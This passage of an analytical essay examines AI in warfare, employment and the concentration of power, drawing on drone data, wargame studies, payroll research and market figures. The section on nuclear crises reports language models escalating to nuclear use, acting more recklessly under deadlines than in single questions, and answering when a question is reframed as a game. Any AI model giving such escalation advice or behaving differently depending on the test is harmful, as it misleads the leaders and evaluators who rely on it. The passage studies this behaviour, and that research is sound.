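The clearest evidence of what AI does in combat comes from Ukraine. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of small strike drones, and an elite pilot with up to 75 per cent. Jamming often cuts the signal just before impact. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the hit rate rises above 80 per cent, after about half an hour of training. If each drone costs $500, the average cost per hit is $2,500 at a 20 per cent hit rate and $625 at 80 per cent, before adding the price of the guidance system.

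A soldier with half an hour of training can therefore outperform an elite pilot. The AI system supplies the skill, but a person still chooses the target, so this is almost purely a case of AI amplifying human intentions. Its effect on deaths is less clear, because better aim may spare bystanders but also kills more of the soldiers being targeted. Penny and colleagues say that drones have made crossing open ground in parts of Ukraine "a death sentence". They add that Ukrainian units have fitted farm drones with stretchers because ordinary rescue became impossible.

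Accounts of military AI can exaggerate how much the machines do alone. In their essay, Penny and colleagues present Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, as proof of what autonomous weapons can do. Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and drove them deep into Russia. According to the essay, the drones destroyed or damaged 41 bombers, but American officials estimated that they hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Ukraine's president said that each drone had a human operator, and AI mainly served as a backup if the signal failed. The essay also credits autonomy with "strategic effect" in recent American operations against Iran and Venezuela, but doesn't explain what the machines did there.

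AI also helps armies decide whom to attack. Israel used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to suggest targets during the war in Gaza that began in 2023. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises a report that officers often approved Lavender's suggestions in under 20 seconds, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly identified. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that such systems only help analysts. If the report is accurate, people had little control over the strikes even though they approved each one.

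This is a problem for the Iwo Jima story. Penny and colleagues write that American commanders wrongly believed their bombardment had destroyed most of the defenders, and that the AI system "cannot make the same error". But real AI systems make errors, and people who are short of time tend to trust the systems' output.

Speed could take people out of the decision. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. Scharre expects this kind of machine control to spread over several decades until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another. Commanders would then be able to change the general plan but not intervene in the fighting. This could happen without any general wanting it. If one army's machines decide faster, its enemies may have to match it, even if they think the machines decide badly.

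Scharre told Rodriguez that he fears a "flash war", by analogy with a stock-market flash crash. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but warring armies have no shared way to pause the fighting. In 2003, automated American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Those accidents did not escalate because people could investigate before anything else happened. People would not have had that chance if both sides' weapons had reacted to the mistake within seconds.

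Nobody has seen a flash war, and armies arguably have good reasons to keep control of their own weapons. Scharre describes American officers as strongly committed to human control, but they have not yet faced an enemy that gains a clear advantage by giving it up.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

If leaders take advice from AI systems, as Andreessen hopes, the content of that advice matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its planned action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

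At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the options involved concessions, from a minimal one up to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was "Return to Start Line", which made up about 7 per cent of all choices and which Payne counts only as a reduction in violence, not as a withdrawal. He calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

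The game's rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a peace agreement. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Some scenarios also included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne found arguments for acting now in every game of that type, but the models were partly repeating their instructions.

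A critique on LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, concerns another rule of the game. To imitate the confusion of war, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, never a milder one. These accidents happened 46 times. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated.

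GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to dismiss. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used these weapons every time and won 75 per cent of the games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it seem far more restrained than it was.

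*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger study. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger, then ran every version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

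The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results can't be due only to different models. It used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games, but almost never recommended using them when it answered a single question and had no opponent to beat.

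The inconsistency of the answers is more troubling than the average. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But a more consistent model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

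The advice also depended on the country. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was about 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes took these into account. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, but those models are now very old.

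By December 2026, newer models have replaced the ones in these two studies as well, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would advise. The studies are better evidence about how to test models, because they show that a model can seem cautious in one setting and reckless in another. A developer who wants to sell an AI adviser to a defence ministry should therefore test it many times, including under deadlines and in long crises.

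A model's answers may not carry over into a leader's decisions, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use, and a leader can ignore bad advice. Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear strategy and wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, is more hopeful about such games. He thinks simulations could help leaders see where crises tend to get out of control and question their assumptions beforehand.

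A Soviet project from the 1980s gives some reason for caution about that. The Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was, using signs such as the size of blood banks. According to Scharre, KGB officers were judged by how much information they sent, so they filled the system with worthless reports. A modern system could process reports far better and still receive worthless ones. No one could properly test its predictions either, because there are no past nuclear surprise attacks to test them on.

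### Human aims and machine tendencies

Many of these dangers begin with what people want. Ukrainian pilots choose targets and AI helps hit them. If officers in Gaza approved targets in 20 seconds, people had decided that 20 seconds was enough and that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable. A president who starts a war because no soldiers will die still intends to start it. A flash war is different because it could start even if each government wanted only to defend itself.

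The models' readiness to threaten nuclear war is harder to classify. Panda and Reddie suspect that it comes from human writing. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. On this account, the models amplify what people wrote to frighten their enemies rather than what they intended to do.

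Training texts could explain a general tendency to make threats, and perhaps even a change of behaviour near a deadline, since desperate leaders in history have gambled too. They less easily explain why a model gives different answers when asked the same question again. Answers can also depend on how a question is framed and which language the model reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country with nuclear weapons against one without them, in a game where a launch would win at once and nobody could retaliate. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes but made a choice when the researchers called it a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An American and a Japanese officer could therefore get different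 advice from the same model about the same crisis, although neither they nor the developer had intended any difference.

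## Whether new work replaces the work AI takes over

Far more people will encounter AI at work than in a war, and many of them fear that it will take their jobs. Andreessen's answer is that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He takes the argument from economics textbooks, and in the essay for a16z it has five steps:

1. The amount of work is not fixed. Economists call the opposite belief, that every task a machine takes leaves less for people to do, the lump-of-labour fallacy.
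2. Machines let businesses produce more with less, so prices fall.
3. Customers who pay less for the old goods have money left to spend on other things.
4. This spending creates new products and industries, which employ the people whom machines replaced.
5. Wages rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them.

The first step is correct. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, but the others found different work. But this shows only that new work can appear. The fourth step also requires people to be better or cheaper than machines at the new work, which the first three steps don't guarantee.

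Suppose AI makes tax advice almost free, and households spend the savings on holidays. The former tax advisers could find work in travel if people still plan the trips and clean the hotel rooms. But if AI systems and robots do those jobs, demand will have grown as Andreessen predicts, with machines doing the new work. Earlier machines were specialised, so a loom that replaced a weaver couldn't then compete with that weaver for a job as a clerk, whereas a general-purpose AI system might learn the new job before the displaced worker does.

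The fifth step also has a gap. Employers pay for what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. If ten clerks process 1,000 invoices a day and AI lets one clerk process them all, the average output per clerk rises tenfold. But a second clerk would add nothing unless there were more invoices, so no employer would have a reason to hire one.

### An example with one occupation

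Whether AI reduces employment in an occupation depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2, a price cut of 1 per cent raises purchases by about 2 per cent.

Suppose there are 100 translators, and AI reduces the labour needed for each page by 30 per cent. The price of a page falls by only 20 per cent, because translation agencies have to pay for the software and may keep some of the savings. With a constant elasticity of *e*, the number of translators becomes

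*100 × 0.7 × 1.25^e*

The 0.7 is the labour still needed per page, and the 1.25 is the old price divided by the new one. Everything in this table starts at 100.

| Elasticity | Pages sold | Translators employed | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 78 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 1.6 | 143 | 100 | 114 |
| 2 | 156 | 109 | 125 |

Employment stays the same if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.6. If the price fell by only 10 per cent, the elasticity would have to be about 3.4, and if the price did not fall at all, 30 translators would lose their jobs whatever the elasticity.

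It therefore matters whether businesses pass their savings on to customers. Genre and Parpais (2026), at the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in the year. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and 31 per cent of those using it had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they did not expect to cut their prices significantly. Competition may force them to cut prices anyway. If it doesn't, Andreessen's second step is much weaker than he assumes, and the savings mostly go to owners or to the remaining staff.

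Elasticity also changes over time. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen describes how nineteenth-century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, while the number of weavers grew. People had owned so few clothes that they bought much more as the price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century they had plenty, and further improvements to the machines reduced the number of jobs.

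Even if we knew every occupation's elasticity, we couldn't add up the results to find the effect on the whole economy. When the elasticity is 2, there are nine more translators, but customers spend 25 per cent more on translation and have less to spend on everything else. Some of the new translation jobs therefore replace jobs in other industries. When the elasticity is 0.5, 22 translators lose their jobs, but customers save money on translation, and spending it elsewhere might create jobs.

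In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 then increased both sales and employment. This is evidence that job gains from higher productivity can outweigh job losses within a firm. But some of the growth may have come from winning customers from rivals, and the AI of those years could do much less than today's.

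### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model covers the whole economy. They set it out for general readers in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which goes to people or machines, depending on who can do it more cheaply. New technology then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

- The displacement effect lowers it, because machines take over tasks that people used to do.
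- The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production increases output, and so the demand for the tasks that people still do.
- The reinstatement effect raises it, because new tasks appear in which people have an advantage.

In a simplified version, where every task receives an equal share of spending,

*total pay = output × share of tasks that people do*

Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, so total pay is 60. AI takes over a sixth of their tasks, which reduces their share to 50 per cent and total pay to 50. Output then grows by 10 per cent, which raises total pay to 55. New tasks raise people's share to 56 per cent, and total pay reaches 61.6. Without the new tasks, total pay would have stayed at 55, less than the original 60, even though output had grown.

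In the model, mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation because it raises output less. If an AI system is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, output might grow by 2 per cent instead of 10, and total pay would be 51 before any new tasks appeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such systems "so-so" technologies. One example would be an automated telephone system that replaces receptionists but frustrates callers.

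New tasks have been a major source of work in the past, but they have not always kept pace with automation. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year through displacement, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, the annual reduction from displacement grew to 0.70 per cent and the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent.

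These figures are inferred from changes in labour's share of income within industries, since nobody can observe the two effects directly. Still, they suggest that the amount of reinstatement varies and that no economic law guarantees it. The model assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks, which has been a safe assumption so far but may not hold as AI becomes more capable.

### If AI can do nearly every task

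Andreessen predicts that if machines replaced all existing human labour, prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could. He says the cycle would repeat if AI then took those jobs too. He doesn't explain why the entrepreneurs would hire people as well as AI.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that people can earn good wages even if AI does everything better, as long as computing is scarce. His argument rests on comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either drug research worth $1,000 or 20 business letters, while a person can write five letters in an hour. Having AI write those five letters would use a quarter of an hour of computing, which could have produced research worth $250. A company would gain by paying a person any wage below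 $250 an hour to write them instead.

But the calculation also implies a cap on wages. If companies build data centres until another hour of computing is worth only $4, the five letters a person writes in an hour would cost $1 of computing, and nobody will pay a person more than that to write them. Restrepo reaches this result for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). If AI can do all valuable work and computing keeps growing, wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

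That wage might buy more than it seems to, because it would pay for whatever a quarter of an hour of computing can make. The best version of Andreessen's point about falling prices is that this could be a lot if AI makes most goods very cheaply. However, AI can't make land, and people would compete with data centres for energy, so a low wage could buy plenty of software and still not cover the rent. Something similar happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull a plough, but once farms had tractors, the animals' work was often worth less than their feed.

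In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that the future of wages depends heavily on whether there is a limit to the complexity of human work. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If machines eventually master everything people can do, wages collapse, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. Wages could rise for years before the collapse, so we couldn't tell from a long period of rising wages which scenario we were in.

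Optimists also argue that people would still have work even if AI had no limits, because customers sometimes want a human being and not only the result. Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, but audiences still watch people play. Patients may want a human nurse, and parents may want a human teacher. As other goods became cheaper, people could spend more of their income on such services. The cost of computing wouldn't cap wages for this work, because no machine could supply what the customer wanted.

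It is hard to say how much work this would support. Many people who say they prefer a human adviser might change their minds if an AI adviser were better, free and available at any hour. Customers would also need incomes. If most income went to a few owners of data centres, everyone else's employment would depend on how many nurses, teachers and musicians those owners wanted to hire.

### What payroll records show

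These arguments concern a future in which AI does far more than it does now. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) contrasts a later a16z essay, whose title calls the AI job apocalypse "a complete fantasy", with reports that AI is already taking jobs from graduates. The employment data so far support neither an apocalypse nor the claim that AI has had no effect.

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

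Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations, so there was no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

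The gap came from less hiring rather than more departures. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. This difference is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. The result also holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

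They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, could be hurting young graduates. The adjustment could also be removing part of AI's real effect, since AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks.

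The ADP firms aren't typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large government survey, where it was too small to rule out chance. The most exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway, but they had returned to roughly their old position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterward.

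*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse. It measured exposure by how people use Claude and compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It detected no effect on employment, but estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with the largest declines among low earners. If that estimate is right, Andreessen's fifth step is failing for those workers. The two papers use different data and compare different groups, so AI could be reducing jobs for some people and pay for others. Still, the mechanism is uncertain, because the other paper found job losses without lower pay.

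### France and Canada

French records show the same drop in hiring among young people. Researchers at the Banque de France and the business school HEC examined hires and departures in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. They had a language model rate each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how well AI could do its tasks. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

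Departures fell almost as much. The number of young people whose permanent contracts ended dropped by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the least exposed. Summarising the study in *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The fall in departures makes the fall in hiring harder to interpret, because two explanations would produce the same figures. AI may have led firms to hire fewer beginners, and employees who saw fewer openings may then have stayed in their jobs. Or employees may have stayed for some other reason, which left firms with fewer vacancies to fill.

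Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it couldn't. But the number of programmers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 rose. A later study by the same agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown would explain that better than AI does.

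The Bank of Canada, however, found that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because people without jobs have had more trouble getting hired. Its comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so causes other than AI have had more time to affect the result.

Most firms' records in these studies end before the best models of late 2026 were released, and many firms were still learning to use much weaker ones. The studies are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the middle of 2026, but they are much less useful for predicting how models that can complete a day's skilled work will affect employment once businesses have reorganised around them.

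### Low unemployment and fewer openings

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, low by historical standards, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Layoffs that companies blame on AI are rare. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

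The count could be too high or too low. Gizmodo notes that critics accuse some companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Other companies may prefer not to mention AI's role. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

Those people may be the larger group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and name AI as one possible cause. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, but it might have slowed even without AI.

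A firm can offer fewer openings without shrinking. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and each year 20 leave and it hires 20 replacements. If only 15 leave and it hires 15, it still has 100 employees and has dismissed nobody, but there are five fewer openings. Most of the people who need those openings are young, because older workers already have jobs.

Some people who miss out are not counted as unemployed, because the unemployment rate includes only people who have no work and are looking for it. Suppose a million young Americans fail to get the office jobs they trained for. If 700,000 take other jobs, 200,000 stay in education and 100,000 keep looking, the unemployment rate rises by only about 0.06 percentage points. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) describes graduates of the most exposed subjects taking jobs in shops and restaurants.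 These graduates count as employed even though they have lost a career, at least for now.

Optimists can fairly say that this is partly what Andreessen predicted, since jobs disappeared in one part of the economy and appeared in another. Goldman estimates that construction jobs for data centres alone are 319,000 above trend. But in step four, the new jobs go to the people whom machines replaced, and a former accounts clerk can't quickly become an electrician. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers may need to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require some kind of credential.

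Workers' share of income can also fall without a fall in total employment. American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. This is consistent with displacement outpacing reinstatement. But the share has been falling, with interruptions, since about 1970, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Workers' pay can also rise while their share falls, if total income grows fast enough.

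### Whether anyone intends the loss

People who hold the amplification view can say that employers have always wanted to cut costs and AI only gives them a better tool. The American payroll data offer some support for this, since employment fell where people used AI to replace tasks but not where they used it to assist. Employers' aims for the technology seem to matter, and a different choice might have kept more people in work.

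But an employer doesn't choose freely if its competitors are cutting their prices. Suppose 20 accountancy firms all want to keep their junior staff, but one replaces its juniors with AI and charges clients 20 per cent less. The others may have to follow or lose their clients. If they follow, the harm is structural, because juniors lose their jobs even at firms whose owners intended to keep them.

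The decline in hiring could also cause a harm that nobody foresees. Junior accountants learn by doing simple work, which partly pays for their training. If AI does that work, training them becomes a pure cost, and a competitor can hire them away once they are good. Each firm would therefore rather let others do the training. If all 20 firms reason this way, they will have no experienced accountants to hire in 15 years, although every one of them wanted some. One firm that kept training juniors couldn't prevent the shortage. (If AI can do the senior accountants' work by then, the firms won't mind, but the accountants will.)

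None of this is new in kind yet, and a slower start to some graduates' careers does little to support the new-risk view. The situation would be new if machines could do most of the work that replaces the old at least as well and as cheaply as people, because nobody has lived in such an economy. Ordinary, legal decisions to save money could bring it about.

Governments could pay firms to train beginners, make it easier to earn the credentials that growing occupations require, or insure workers against a fall in wages. These measures would help if enough new work appears but the people who need it lack the training. If wages fell towards the cost of computing, retraining would only move people from one badly paid job to another. They would need an income that didn't come from work, and they would have lost the power to bargain by refusing to work. Laws against misuse would not help in either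 case.

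## Whether AI spreads power or concentrates it

People who can refuse to work have some power over those who need their work, even if they own nothing. If machines could do the work, the workers would lose that power and somebody else might gain it. Andreessen expects AI to make ordinary people more powerful, because companies will sell it to everyone. Many of his critics expect a few companies and governments to become more powerful than anyone has ever been.

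Power, wealth and market share are easy to confuse in this argument. Power is the ability to get what one wants even when others object, wealth is the value of what somebody owns, and market share is a company's portion of sales in its market. A person can have power without wealth, since a general with no savings may still be able to overthrow a government. One of the three can also spread while another concentrates. For example, ten companies might each have a tenth of the market for AI tutors while all renting their computers from one supplier that could shut any of them down.

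### The argument from mass markets

Andreessen's argument in the essay for a16z has three premises and a conclusion:

- The owner of a technology earns more by selling it to everyone than by keeping it.
- Competing sellers cut their prices until almost everyone can afford it.
- Customers therefore get most of the value that the technology creates.
- So AI will empower individuals instead of concentrating wealth.

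He adds the condition that AI companies have to compete in a free market.

History strongly supports the third premise. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

The conclusion is weaker, because a technology can spread while the wealth and some political power go to one person, as happened in Andreessen's own example. He describes how Tesla used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars for more people. Andreessen points out that selling these cars made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. Musk then spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections and went on to lead a government programme that cut federal agencies.

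AI can concentrate power even when customers get nearly all the value. Suppose an AI service is worth $200 a year to each of its billion users, who pay $20 for it. The users keep $180 billion of the value, or 90 per cent, and the company receives $20 billion. The company can decide in one meeting to spend $1 billion on lobbying to change a law. To match that, someone would have to collect a dollar from every user, most of whom have never heard of the law.

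The first premise, that a company gains more by selling a product than by keeping it, holds for cars because Tesla has no use for millions of them, but it doesn't hold for every product. A trading firm that could predict share prices would make more by trading than by selling its predictions. An AI model that could run businesses or invent better AI might also be worth more to its owner than customers would pay for it.

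### The market in late 2026

No company has a monopoly on frontier AI, but the group competing there is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one score for each model. In its figures from May 2026, at least four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had models within five points of the top score, and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten. For comparison, OpenAI took about eight months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the leaders means little.

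The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI support Andreessen in one respect. Both companies spend more than they earn, so they are not keeping most of the value they create, at least for now. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The companies may be accepting these losses in the hope of dominating the market later.

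Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so very few newcomers could match it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the largest data-centre companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. When computing is scarce, its owners can decide who gets to use it.

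The evidence that AI is spreading is just as strong. More than a billion people use it, many of them for free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and developers in several countries keep releasing new ones. The French company Mistral released one with a trillion parameters in October 2026, and Amazon followed in December with Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

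Open-weight models are usually months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release their parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of the gap, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| What the tests measured | Date | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
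| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | about 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open models may be further behind than they appear on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

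These comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and open-weight models are four months behind the released version, the public is seven months behind the company. The company may have good reasons to wait, as when OpenAI shelved another model in September because it fell short in safety tests. But longer testing also extends the time when only the developer's staff can use the model.

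A four-month gap matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 26 per cent ahead, which most customers would hardly notice. If AI speeds up AI research so much that capability doubles every two months, the leader is four times as capable.

How much someone can do with a model's parameters also depends on their computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of the best models within a year. But a home computer can run perhaps one copy of such a model, while a data centre can run millions. So AI gives individuals much more ability than they had, and gives large organisations more still, as Toyama's law would predict.

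Spreading power can also be harmful. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Governments could reduce that danger by restricting open models, but this would leave more power with the companies that own closed ones.

### Why rulers have needed other people

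Political power is limited because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to collect taxes, guard prisons and run the railways, and those people can refuse.

In March 1920 German soldiers under Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin and drove out the elected government. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

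Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government dismissed him, and other commanders carried out the orders. Plenty of dictators have found all the helpers they needed, but having to keep them paid and reasonably loyal limited what they could do.

The need for helpers also makes plots hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup requires 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90 per cent. Real plotters recruit people they trust and watch one another, so the difference is smaller in practice, but replacing 990 people with machines would still make a plot much safer for the plotters.

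### AI-enabled coups

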